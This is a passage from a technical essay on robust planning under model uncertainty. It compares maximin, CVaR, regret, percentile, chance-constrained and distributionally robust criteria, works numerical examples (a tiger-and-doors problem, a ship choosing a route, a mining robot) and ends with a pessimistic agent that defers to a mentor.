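| 95% | 78.0% | open at a lead of three | 2.46 | 5.16 |
| 99% | 75.8% | open at a lead of four | 1.28 | 4.19 |
| 99.9% | 73.3% | walk away | 0 | 0 |

All three levels are common conventions, and the data are the same in each row. The guaranteed value falls gradually as the interval widens, reaching 0 at an accuracy of about 73.6%. But the policy changes abruptly at that point, and the value at the most likely accuracy drops from 4.19 to 0.

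One proposed fix is to replace the set's sharp boundary with weights, so that doubtful models count for less. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, point out that this amounts to putting a probability on every model, which makes the agent a Bayesian. They reply that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host who knows where the prize is never opens the door that hides it, so the probability that he does is exactly zero. This is a good defence when the rules of a situation exclude a model, but nothing about a sensor excludes an accuracy of 73.3% while allowing 75.8%.

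Collecting more data is a better solution. With 850 correct readings out of 1,000, the agent opens at a lead of three at all three confidence levels. An agent can therefore compute its policy for several interval widths, and if the policy changes, it has too little data to settle the decision.

### Evidence that makes the agent worse off

Free evidence can hurt a maximin agent, even though it should never hurt an agent that can ignore it. Suppose someone tosses two coins independently. Coin X is fair, and coin Y lands heads with an unknown probability b, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A bet pays 2 if X lands heads and loses 1 if X lands tails. Its expected value is 0.5 whatever b is, so the agent accepts it.

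Before the agent sees either coin, someone tells it whether the two coins landed the same way. The chance that they did is one half for any b. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X is heads is b if the coins match and 1 − b if they differ.

| What the agent hears | Chance that X is heads | Expected value of the bet | Worst case over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coins match | b | 3b − 1 | −1 |
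| The coins differ | 1 − b | 2 − 3b | −1 |

The agent now refuses the bet whichever answer it hears. It could have predicted this, and would have paid up to 0.5 to avoid hearing the answer. The average of 3b − 1 and 2 − 3b is 0.5 for every b, so refusing in both cases gives up 0.5 in every possible model. The agent's mistake is to assume b = 0 after one answer and b = 1 after the other, although b can't be both.

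Statisticians call this widening of a probability "dilation". It can happen when evidence ties a well-understood quantity to an obscure one. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) discusses a puzzle in which a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports only that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails. Someone who has no idea who would win such a fight may now feel unsure about the coin too.

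A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good expresses the idea that rational agents value evidence. Molinari (2023) notes in *Trust the Evidence* that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise probabilities. Molinari proposes instead that such agents should defer to their better-informed selves, and so still value evidence in one sense.

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the apparent inconsistency comes from confusing two games. In both, an adversarial bookmaker chooses a model from the set. The bookmaker chooses before the evidence arrives in the first game and afterwards in the second. They prove that the plan with the best worst case at the outset is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, so neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In the second game, the equilibrium strategy is to update every model and then take the worst case.

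The bias of coin Y doesn't change when the agent hears the answer, so the agent is in the first game. It should plan to accept the bet and then accept it. Refusing would be right in the second game, because there the bookmaker also hears the answer and can make better use of it. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents don't face a bookmaker. An agent can still ask whether what it is unsure of could have changed in response to the evidence.

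They also work out when an agent should ignore evidence. Some optimal plan ignores the evidence if, for every distribution the set allows for the quantity that determines the payoff, the set contains a model with that distribution in which the evidence is independent of the quantity. The coin problem meets this condition because Y could also be fair, in which case hearing whether the coins match gives no information about X.

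Sometimes the right plan uses the evidence without updating on it in the usual way. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another that has no prize behind it. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses between the other two doors when the prize is behind the contestant's own door. Always switching to the remaining door wins two thirds of the time, however the host chooses. Now suppose that switching carries a tiny penalty.

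- Always switching is still the best plan.
- A contestant who ignores which door the host opened sees no reason to pay the penalty, stays with the first door and wins one third of the time.
- A contestant who updates every model and takes the worst case switches slightly less than half the time, and so wins about half the time.

An agent that computes a new worst case after every observation has this problem, but it can avoid it by computing its whole policy in advance and following it. In practice, a policy for every history may be too large to compute in advance, which is one reason to replan.

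### Plans that stay consistent

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, give a condition under which an agent can replan without contradicting itself. They assume that the agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every step and is dynamically consistent, meaning that if it will prefer one plan to another whatever it learns next, it prefers that plan now. They prove that such an agent updates each model by Bayes' rule and has a rectangular set of models.

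Rectangular here has much the same meaning as in a robust MDP, where nature chooses separately at each state. A set of models is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with any member's probabilities for what happens after it, where that second member can differ for each possible observation. Grünwald and Halpern show that for a single observation, this guarantees that updating every model and then choosing the action with the best worst case is also optimal from the start.

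The set in the coin problem is not rectangular. Making it rectangular would add a model with b = 0 when the coins match and b = 1 when they differ. In that model X never lands heads, although everyone knows that X is fair. The agent would then refuse the bet before hearing any evidence, which is consistent but gives up 0.5.

Epstein and Schneider discuss a similar case with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent thinks there could be anywhere from 15 to 45 blue balls. It can bet on "red or green" or on "blue or green", and after the draw it will learn whether the ball is green before it learns the exact colour.

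| Set of models | Worst chance for "red or green" | Worst chance for "blue or green" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Rectangular | 1/2 | 4/9 |

With the original set, the agent prefers betting on "blue or green", which covers exactly 60 of the 90 balls, to betting on "red or green". If it learns that the ball is not green, it switches to "red or green", because the lowest chance of winning is then 2/5 for red and 1/3 for blue. If the ball is green, both bets win. So the agent expects to end up either indifferent or in favour of the bet it now rejects. The rectangular set removes this conflict by reversing the first preference, but to do so it has to include models in which the chance of red is as high as 5/9, even though the agent knows that it is 1/3.

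Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example, but consider it natural in many others, including typical problems in macroeconomics and finance. Their rectangularity condition works well when the agent's doubts concern one step at a time. Whether a set meets the condition also depends on the order in which the agent learns facts. A set that is rectangular for an agent that first learns whether the ball is green may not be for one that first learns whether it is red.

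Robust planners that use the Bellman equation rely on rectangular sets, so their plans are consistent but may be too cautious.

### Tests that the agent never runs

A maximin agent can also fail to look for evidence that would help it. Suppose an action is either safe, with a gain of 10 in each of 1,000 rounds, or so dangerous that the agent should never take it. An inspection with a penalty of 1 would reveal which. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The worst case after inspecting is −1, so the agent does nothing and never learns whether the action is safe.

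| Plan | If the action is safe | If the action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, then act accordingly | +9,999 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The maximin agent does nothing, because the worst case of inspecting is −1. A Bayesian agent inspects if it thinks the action has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being safe. Adding more rounds doesn't change the maximin agent's choice, because inspecting gains nothing in the dangerous model, however many rounds there are. Not inspecting also keeps the dangerous model in the set, so the agent makes the same choice next time.

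A maximin agent does explore in some problems. In Grand-Clément's example with a good and a bad state, each possible model has an action that leads to the good state, so learning helps in both models and the agent learns. The agent does not explore when the set of models includes one in which exploring gains nothing and there is a fallback that needs no information. A safe fallback is one of the conditions that favour maximin, but it can also stop the agent from learning.

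The objection is weaker when the only way to test an action is to take it, as with the action that needed about 30,000 clean trials. In such cases, refusing to experiment is often sensible.

Two possible remedies come from outside the maximin rule. When testing is easy, the designer can separate learning from acting, as Suilen and colleagues did when they collected data with an optimistic policy and used maximin only for the final choice. The agent might also defer to a mentor who knows more.

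Even an agent that does collect data may not learn from it if the unknown probabilities can differ at every step. In an example from Epstein and Schneider, a quantity goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of going up lies in a fixed interval, say from 40% to 60%. After 10,000 steps, 55% of them upwards, the worst-case chance of going up at the next step is still 40%. Epstein and Schneider present this lasting doubt as something their theory can accommodate, and the theory also allows intervals that change with the data.

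### Is the loss already in the utilities?

Supporters of expected utility argue that an agent that has valued the catastrophe properly doesn't need maximin, because its calculation already includes the loss and maximin would count it twice. For example, raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even probability, so the agent becomes more careful without a new rule.

This reply is convincing when the agent knows how large the loss can be and can estimate its probability, but it runs into difficulty when losses have no clear upper limit. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 5, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 25, and each further tenfold increase makes the loss five times less likely. The expected loss is 14 if the agent counts only losses up to 1,000, 126 if it counts losses up to a million, and 8,190 if it counts losses up to a trillion, even though a loss of a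 trillion has a probability of only 1 in 244 million. Larger losses contribute more to the total, so the expected loss depends on where the agent stops counting.

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that standard statistics can lead to this situation. He asks how much consumption a society should give up today to have one extra unit for certain in the distant future. Let C be future consumption, with today's set to 1. An extra unit is worth more to a poorer society, in proportion to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a society with a tenth of today's consumption values the unit 100 times as highly. Writing Y for the logarithm of C, the amount to give up is

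β × E[exp(−ηY)]

where β discounts the future. Weitzman's argument then runs as follows:

1. If Y has a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is finite, because the probability of a very low Y falls faster than exp(−ηY) rises.
2. Nobody knows the spread, so the society has to estimate it from a limited number of observations. With a standard prior that favours no particular scale, averaging over the possible spreads replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution.
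3. The tails of a Student-t distribution shrink only as a power of Y, while exp(−ηY) grows exponentially as Y falls. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations the society has.

A finite sample contains few or no extreme events, so it can't rule out a spread large enough to make them matter.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He derives it from the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. If that rate is 100 times current consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption in the worst possible outcome is about 100 times as valuable at the second floor as at the first. His "dismal theorem" states that, for any given amount of data, the amount to give up grows without limit as the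 rate rises and the floor falls. If the floor is fixed, enough data eventually bring that amount close to its true value.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on society's aversion to risk. Weitzman acknowledges that the answer becomes finite if the prior gives much less weight to very large spreads, but adds that the answer then depends heavily on that prior. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

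Weitzman also suggests that his result removes the need for a separate aversion to unknown probabilities, because expected utility already produces extreme caution when the spread is unknown. This supports the reply that the utilities already account for the loss, but the agent's decision may still depend on an arbitrary floor.

If an action could cause a loss of unknown size, a Bayesian agent has to decide how far into the tail of the loss distribution to count. Maximin requires a similar decision, because someone has to choose the largest loss and the highest probability to include in the uncertainty set. The two-door problem avoids this difficulty because the tiger's penalty is fixed and a Bayesian agent needs only weights for the sensor's accuracy.

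## Which criteria lie between the nominal and the maximin policy?

An agent that doesn't trust its model enough to follow the nominal policy, but finds maximin too cautious, can use one of several intermediate criteria. These differ in whether they need probabilities and in how they treat a very unlikely disaster.

Suppose a ship can take a direct route through an icy strait or a detour around it. Its owners have three models of the ice. For each model, the table gives the owners' estimate of how likely it is and the expected total reward of each route if the model is true.

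| | Mild ice (20%) | Typical ice (79%) | Severe ice (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 6 | −100 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Typical ice is the nominal model. The criteria score the routes as follows.

| Criterion | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | 6 | 2 | direct |
| Average over the models (Bayesian) | 5.74 | 2 | direct |
| Worst-case value (maximin) | −100 | 2 | detour |
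| Half nominal value, half worst-case value | −47 | 2 | detour |
| 70% worst model, 30% best model | −67 | 2 | detour |
| Value reached with at least 95% probability | 6 | 2 | direct |
| Average of the worst 5% | −15.2 | 2 | detour |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 102 | 8 | detour |
| Guaranteed improvement, if the detour is the baseline | −102 | 0 | detour |
| Guaranteed improvement, if the direct route is the baseline | 0 | −8 | direct |
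| Average, if no model may give less than 0 | excluded | 2 | detour |
| Average, if the chance of less than 0 may be at most 5% | 5.74 | 2 | direct |
| Average after an adversary moves 5 points of probability | 0.24 | 2 | detour |

### Mixing the worst case with another model

Maximin treats the nominal model as just one member of the uncertainty set, although it is usually the agent's best guess. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore give each policy the score

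λ × V(π, M̂) + (1 − λ) × min over M in U of V(π, M)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. This requires a nominal model and an uncertainty set, but no probabilities for the other models. The ship should take the direct route only if λ is above 96%.

The agent doesn't have to fix λ in advance. If the ship takes the direct route with probability p, its nominal value is 2 + 4p and its worst-case value is 2 − 102p, so each extra point of nominal value lowers the worst-case value by 25.5. The owners can judge whether that trade-off is acceptable more easily than they can choose λ in the abstract. When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor compute the whole trade-off curve with a form of linear programming that moves from one corner of the curve to the next. This can take exponential time in theory, but they report that it works well in practice.

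One example of the tradeoff between nominal and worst-case cost is a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it ages. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, had a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy at the other end of the tradeoff curve had a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. The owner can therefore lower the worst-case cost by about 12% by accepting a nominal cost about 12% higher.

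Uncertain transitions make the problem much harder, because the best action can depend on how the agent reached its present state. In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent can take a sure reward of 5 or an uncertain action worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst one. With equal weight on the two models (λ = 1/2), the uncertain action is better if the agent would have reached this state in either model. But if the agent arrived by a path that leads there only in the worst model, it should take the sure 5, because the uncertain action is then worth only 4.

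The formula has no cut-off for rare disasters, because it gives the worst model a weight of 1 − λ whether that model's probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. Even at λ = 0.9, close to the nominal policy's value of 1, it treats severe ice as ten times more likely than the owners think. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the formula would select the detour even at λ = 0.999.

Saghafian (2015), in *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, mixes the worst model with the best one instead of the nominal one. For a single decision, the score is

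α × min over M of V(π, M) + (1 − α) × max over M of V(π, M)

This is called the α-maximin criterion, and α measures the agent's pessimism. It also requires only a set of models. In a POMDP, the agent applies the same mixture to the future value of each action, picking the worst and best models separately at every step.

The value function may stop being convex in the belief, and standard POMDP solvers rely on convexity. Saghafian proves that it remains convex over a finite horizon if the same model is worst at every belief. This condition holds, for example, when one model's observations are less informative than all the others', as with the least accurate sensor in the two-door problem.

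Saghafian also bounds how much an agent using this criterion can lose by not knowing the true model. The bound goes to 0 as the models become more alike, but it is very loose. With two states, two observations, a discount factor of 0.9 and models that differ by at most 0.001 in each joint probability of a next state and observation, the long-run bound is about 23 times the largest immediate reward, even though no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 times that reward.

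A numerical example offers some support for intermediate pessimism. Saghafian compared values of α across 231 starting beliefs in a problem with three models. The average loss was lowest at α = 0.7, and values from about 0.6 to 0.9 gave a lower average loss than either extreme. However, the test treated the three models as equally likely, and a Bayesian policy with equal weights would by definition have the lowest average loss on it. The rewards also lay between 1.0 and 1.8, so the example contains no catastrophe.

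A large best-case payoff can also outweigh a disaster in the score. If the direct route were worth 300 in mild ice, its score at α = 0.7 would be +20, and the ship would sail through the strait even if the probability of mild ice were 1 in a million.

### Percentiles

With probabilities for the models, an agent can set aside a small share of bad cases. A percentile criterion chooses the policy with the highest y such that

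P(V(π, M) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over the possible models. With ε = 5%, y is the value that the policy reaches with at least 95% probability. Delage and Mannor applied this criterion to MDPs with uncertain rewards and transitions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but object that it is not fully Bayesian and gives no bound on performance.

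The lack of a bound is a serious problem when an action can be catastrophic. The direct route is worth at least 6 with 99% probability, so the 5% rule gives it a score of 6. The score would still be 6 if severe ice meant a loss of a million. The ship switches to the detour only when ε falls below 1%, and the switch is abrupt.

The choice also depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Suppose the ship makes ten voyages, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster. Each voyage passes the 5% rule on its own, but the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%, so the ten voyages together might fail it.

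### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the percentile with the average of everything below it. For a reward X and a cut-off α, a formula that also works when several cases have the same value is

CVaR(X) = max over w of {w − E[max(w − X, 0)]/α}

For the direct route with α = 5%, the best w is 6. The expected shortfall below 6 is 1% of 106, or 1.06, which gives 6 − 1.06/0.05 = −15.2. Averaging the worst 5% of cases gives the same result, since they consist of 1 percentage point of probability at −100 and 4 percentage points at 6.

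CVaR still counts a disaster rarer than its cut-off. It multiplies the disaster's probability by 1/α, which is 20 here, and fills the rest of the tail with the next-worst cases. If severe ice had a probability of 0.1%, the direct route would score 3.9 and the ship would take it. At the same probability, a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 would lower the score to −14.1, and the ship would take the detour. This sensitivity to the size of the loss is a major advantage over a percentile. But like an uncertainty set built from multiples of the estimates, CVaR gives no protection against a disaster that the agent considers impossible.

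The same formula can apply to bad luck within one model, with X as the reward that the agent actually receives. In a POMDP, X can also be the reward in each state that the agent might be in. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, compare three places to apply it:

- To the total reward. This targets bad runs directly, but the agent has to keep track of the whole distribution of totals, which makes planning very hard.
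- To the next belief at every step. The agent then averages over the worst beliefs that it might hold next, and its pessimism compounds as it looks further ahead.
- To the immediate reward over the current belief. The agent averages over the worst states it might be in now, and otherwise plans as usual.

They choose the last of these, because an ordinary planner can then do the work with nothing changed except the reward calculation.

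In the two-door problem, an agent at a lead of three puts the chance of meeting the tiger at 0.55%. Under CVaR with a cut-off of 5%, that chance counts as 11%, and the value of opening the door falls from 9.4 to −2.0. The best rule by this criterion is to wait for a lead of five. If the sensor is 85% accurate, the actual value of that rule is 2.84, compared with 5.16 for the nominal policy. If the sensor is only 70% accurate, the rule reduces the chance of meeting the tiger from 7.3% to 1.4%, but the extra listening offsets most of that benefit, so the value improves only from −4.43 to −3.71.

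### Guarantees for planning with particles

Pariente and Indelman's guarantees, published in September 2026, cover two kinds of error. One arises because the planner samples only some of the beliefs that might follow each action. Suppose it samples N next beliefs at each of D steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of a given policy's value is off by no more than

Δ × D(D + 1)/2 × √(ln[2(N^D − 1)/(δ(N − 1))]/(2N))

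where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest immediate cost. The cut-off α doesn't appear, so a more cautious planner needs no more samples for the same bound.

This improves on applying CVaR to future beliefs, where the corresponding bound grows by a factor of 1/α at every step. With α = 0.1, five steps would multiply it by 100,000. But Δ includes the catastrophic loss, so the bound can still exceed the gain at stake. For the two-door rewards, that gain is 10, but a planner that looks three steps ahead and samples 1,000 beliefs at each step has a 95% guarantee of being within only about 62, even though its tree contains about a billion beliefs.

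The other error comes from approximating the belief with particles. The bound on this error is proportional to Δ/α and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of particles, so an agent that lowers α from 10% to 1% needs about 100 times as many particles for the same bound. It needs more because CVaR depends on the tail of the belief, where there are few particles. If no particle falls in a dangerous state, the calculated CVaR omits the danger.

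Pariente and Indelman tested the method with two planners on four tasks, using α = 0.1 and 200 particles, fewer than their theorem requires. In one task, a step in a danger area gains 10 with 90% probability and loses 90 otherwise, for an average of 0, so an ordinary planner gains nothing on average by avoiding the area. It spent an average of 4.03 steps there, compared with 0.04 when it used CVaR.

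In a task where a robot had to push an object past an obstacle, caution reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run with one planner, but the robot reached its goal in only 33% of runs instead of 64%. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α.

Pariente and Indelman also claim that their method gave the best average over the worst tenth of runs in every task, but in their detailed results, a planner that applied CVaR to future beliefs did at least slightly better in three of the four tasks. A method that limits risk at each step does not necessarily give the best protection over a whole run, and they acknowledge that it may underestimate the danger when losses at different steps tend to occur together.

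### Regret

A policy can have a terrible value in some model simply because every policy does badly there. Minimax regret takes this into account by comparing each policy with the best one for the same model. Regan and Boutilier define it in three steps, which for a general set of models are:

1. The regret of π in model M is the highest value that any policy can achieve in M, minus V(π, M).
2. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over the models in U.
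3. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest maximum regret.

The agent needs a set of models but no probabilities. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in any model in the set.

Minimising maximum regret corrects one of maximin's worst failures. In the earlier inspection problem, the maximin agent never checked whether a valuable action was safe. An agent that minimises maximum regret does inspect, because the maximum regret is only 1 for inspecting and 10,000 for doing nothing.

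For the ship, the direct route has a regret of 102 in severe ice and the detour a regret of 8 in mild ice, so the ship takes the detour. The choice changes if the forgone gain is large enough. If the direct route were worth 200 in mild ice, the detour's maximum regret would be 198, and the ship would take the direct route even if severe ice were far more likely than mild. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it gives full weight to rare windfalls as well as rare disasters.

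Allowing the owners to choose a route at random makes the criterion riskier still. With the original numbers, maximum regret is lowest when they take the direct route with probability 7.3%. The regret is then 7.4 in both mild and severe ice, compared with 8 for always taking the detour. Few owners would accept a 7.3% chance of sending the ship into a strait where it might lose 100 just to reduce their maximum regret by 0.6.

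Minimax regret is also harder to compute than maximin. Regan and Boutilier study MDPs in which only the rewards are uncertain. Letting an adversary choose the rewards separately at every step would give it too much power, so their method alternates between two problems. The first finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions and rival policies. The second finds the reward function and rival for which that policy has the most regret, and adds them to the list. The method needed few rounds in practice, but each round can be slow because the second problem has a binary variable for every state-action pair.

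### Improvement over a known policy

A hospital or company usually has a policy already, and a manager may want a guarantee that a new one will be no worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy that maximises

min over M in U of [V(π, M) − V(π_B, M)]

where π_B is the baseline, the policy in current use. The baseline itself scores 0, so the chosen policy can never do worse than the baseline in any model in the set.

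A common alternative accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value is at least as high as the baseline's best-case value. Petrik and colleagues object that this compares the policies under different models, and they use a small example to show how much that matters.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss between actions 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

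The coin toss is better than the baseline by 0.5 in both models, and neither action alone guarantees any improvement. But the common test compares a policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, so the coin toss fails it (1.5 is below 2), and so would the baseline itself.

The better comparison is difficult to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, which makes maximin easy to compute. The problem becomes easy if the agent knows the exact outcome probabilities of the baseline's actions, because the baseline's value is then the same in every model and the problem reduces to maximin. Their approximate method assumes this knowledge. The resulting policy can keep the baseline's action in states where the alternatives are poorly understood and change it elsewhere.

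They defend the assumption by arguing that the data usually come from running the baseline. That is reasonable for common outcomes but dangerous if the baseline carries a small risk of catastrophe. The records may contain no disaster, as with the action that had 500 clean trials, and the approximation would then treat the baseline's risk as exactly 0.

The exact criterion can also preserve a dangerous baseline, because "safe" means no worse than present practice. If the ship already takes the direct route through the strait, the owners keep it there because the detour is worse by 8 in mild ice. They would also keep the detour if the ship already took it, and neither decision depends on the probability of severe ice.

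### Guarantees and limits on failure

An agent can also keep expected reward as its objective and rule out some policies in advance. One version is

maximise the expected reward, subject to every possible total being at least t

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) uses a mining robot as an example. The ore has a 90% chance of being type 1 and is otherwise type 2. Each type has its own mining method, and using the wrong one ends in failure. The robot can also use a sensor that always identifies the ore, or a safe method that works 60% of the time and does no harm otherwise. Mined ore is worth 100, and each step of delay halves its value.

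| Plan | Expected reward | Lowest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the ore is type 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Use the sensor first | 25 | 25 |
| Try the safe method twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |

With a required minimum of 5, the last plan is best. It is worth 12 more on average than the plan with the highest minimum, and it still avoids failure completely.

To find such plans, Chatterjee and colleagues first work out which actions can still meet the minimum after each history. This depends only on which states are possible, since probabilities don't affect the worst outcome. An ordinary planner then chooses among the permitted actions. The agent has to track both its belief and how much reward it still needs. For example, the robot may retry the safe method after one failure but must use the sensor after two, even though its belief about the ore is the same both times.

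The guarantee holds only if the agent knows every possible outcome, and it covers each outcome no matter how unlikely. In the two-door problem, a required minimum of 0 therefore makes the agent walk away at once, as the textbook maximin rule does. The criterion suits problems like the mining robot's, where a test can rule out the dangerous state altogether.

With a noisy sensor, a limit on the chance of failure is more practical:

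maximise the expected reward, subject to P(failure) ≤ τ

To apply a limit on the probability of failure, the agent needs that probability and a definition of failure. Like a percentile, the limit does not measure how bad the failure is. A 5% limit permits the direct route whether severe ice means a loss of 100 or 10,000, and a 0.5% limit forbids it in both cases. Under the 5% limit, the expected reward might still rule the route out.

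Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, apply such a limit to a robot among an unknown number of moving objects. Their method, published in July 2026, represents the objects by weighted particles. The total weight Λ of the particles in positions that would make the robot unsafe is the expected number of objects there. If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that none is there is e^(−Λ). The robot therefore has to keep

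Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ))

which is about 0.051 for a 5% limit. At each moment, a controller makes the smallest change to the robot's intended movement that keeps Λ within the limit.

The controller can guarantee this between sensor readings, when the belief changes smoothly. A new reading can suddenly put probability on an unsafe position, for instance when an object comes into view. Han and colleagues therefore plan with a stricter limit and keep the difference as a margin. With a true limit of 5% and a planning limit of 1%, a reading can raise Λ by as much as 0.041 without breaking the true limit. But the controller doesn't ensure the robot regains its margin before the next reading.

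In three simulated obstacle courses, the robot collided in 0–1% of runs with the new controller and in 19–64% with one that ignored the obstacles' motion. Much of that difference may come from predicting motion at all rather than from the belief limit. A better test of the limit had the robot keep four moving objects in view. Controllers that used the same filter but reduced each object to a single estimated position failed in 31 and 49 of 100 runs. The new controller failed in 5 runs with a 20% planning limit and in none with a 1% limit.

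The limit applies at each moment, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. With independent risks of 1% at each of 100 moments, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. The calculation also assumes the filter's belief is correct.

### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Percentiles, CVaR and limits on failure all depend on probabilities that may be wrong. A distributionally robust objective allows for this by taking the worst case over the weights on the models:

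maximise the minimum, over w′ in W, of Σ w′(M) V(π, M)

The set W contains the distributions that the agent considers close enough to its estimate w. The agent applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to the weights on the models, so a wider W again moves it from the Bayesian policy towards maximin.

Suppose an adversary may move up to δ of the probability from one model to another. It moves probability from mild ice to severe ice, and each percentage point it moves lowers the direct route's average by 1.1. The average starts at 5.74, so the ship takes the direct route only if δ is below 3.4%.

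CVaR is a special case of this objective. The average of the worst 5% equals the lowest average an adversary can reach by reweighting the models, if no model's weight may exceed 20 times its estimated probability. In the ship example, the adversary raises the chance of severe ice to 20% and leaves an 80% chance of typical ice, which again gives −15.2.

The shape of W matters most for a disaster that the agent has never seen. If the owners put the chance of severe ice at 0 and that of typical ice at 80%, any multiple of their estimate for severe ice is still 0. An adversary that can move probability freely between models can still give severe ice a positive probability, and the ship then takes the detour if δ is above 4.4%. With a loss of 10,000, a δ of 0.05% is enough. The owners would have to justify δ to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, with no record of severe ice from which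 to estimate it.

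## Can the agent avoid the choice by asking for help?

### What an answer is worth

An agent that is unsure which policy to follow can sometimes ask someone who knows more. Asking makes sense if the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking.

Suppose the agent in the two-door problem thinks there is a 30% chance that its sensor is 70% accurate and a 70% chance that it is 85% accurate. A technician knows the true accuracy. If the technician reports 85%, the agent opens a door at the best lead for that accuracy. If the technician reports 70%, it walks away. Without the answer, the agent has to walk away or pick one lead to use for both possible accuracies.

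| Loss | Best value without the answer | Value with the answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.28 (open at a lead of three) | 3.61 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0 (walk away) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 10,000 | 0 (walk away) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Let r be the chance of the weaker sensor, v what the rule earns with the better sensor and u what it loses with the weaker one. The answer is then worth

the smaller of r × u and (1 − r) × v

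An agent that would have opened a door gains r × u from the answer, because it can now stop when the sensor is bad. An agent that would have walked away gains (1 − r) × v, because it can now play when the sensor is good. The first case applies with a loss of 100, where the answer is worth 0.3 × 4.43 ≈ 1.33. The second applies with a loss of 1,000, where it is worth 0.7 × 3.32 ≈ 2.32.

The answer is worth less when the possible loss is 10,000 than when it is 1,000. Without the answer, the agent would decline to play in both cases, so the answer can help only by letting it play, and playing is worth less when the tiger is more dangerous. For an agent with a safe fallback, an answer is worth at most the gain it could make possible.

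The first row slightly overstates the value of asking. An agent that treats contradictory reports as a sign that it has the weaker sensor can earn about 2.42 without help, so the answer is worth about 1.2 to it. At the larger losses, even this agent walks away, so those rows don't change.

Someone who knows where the tiger is would be even more useful. If their answer is always right, it is worth about 7.6 with a loss of 100 and the full 10 with a loss of 1,000. If it is right 99% of the time, opening the door immediately is worth 8.9 with a loss of 100 but −0.1 with a loss of 1,000, so with the larger loss the agent should still listen for itself.

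Neither the nominal agent nor the maximin agent would pay for any of this advice about the sensor. The nominal agent is certain that the sensor is 85% accurate, so it expects to learn nothing. The maximin agent walks away without paying, just as it refused to pay for an inspection. The nominal agent's refusal is more dangerous. After 500 trials without a loss of an action that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000, it estimates the risk as 0 and would pay nothing for a warning, even though a reliable warning before each use would save it 10 per use on average.

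### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get around this by giving a maximin agent a separate rule for asking. The agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, and who takes over the choice of action when the agent defers. The agent keeps a probability for each of a countable set of possible environments and for each of a countable set of policies that the mentor might follow. It updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

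1. It takes the most probable environment, then the next most probable, and so on until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β. These form its uncertainty set.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one environment and one mentor policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that policy would earn in that environment. Call this X.
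4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it follows the maximin policy.

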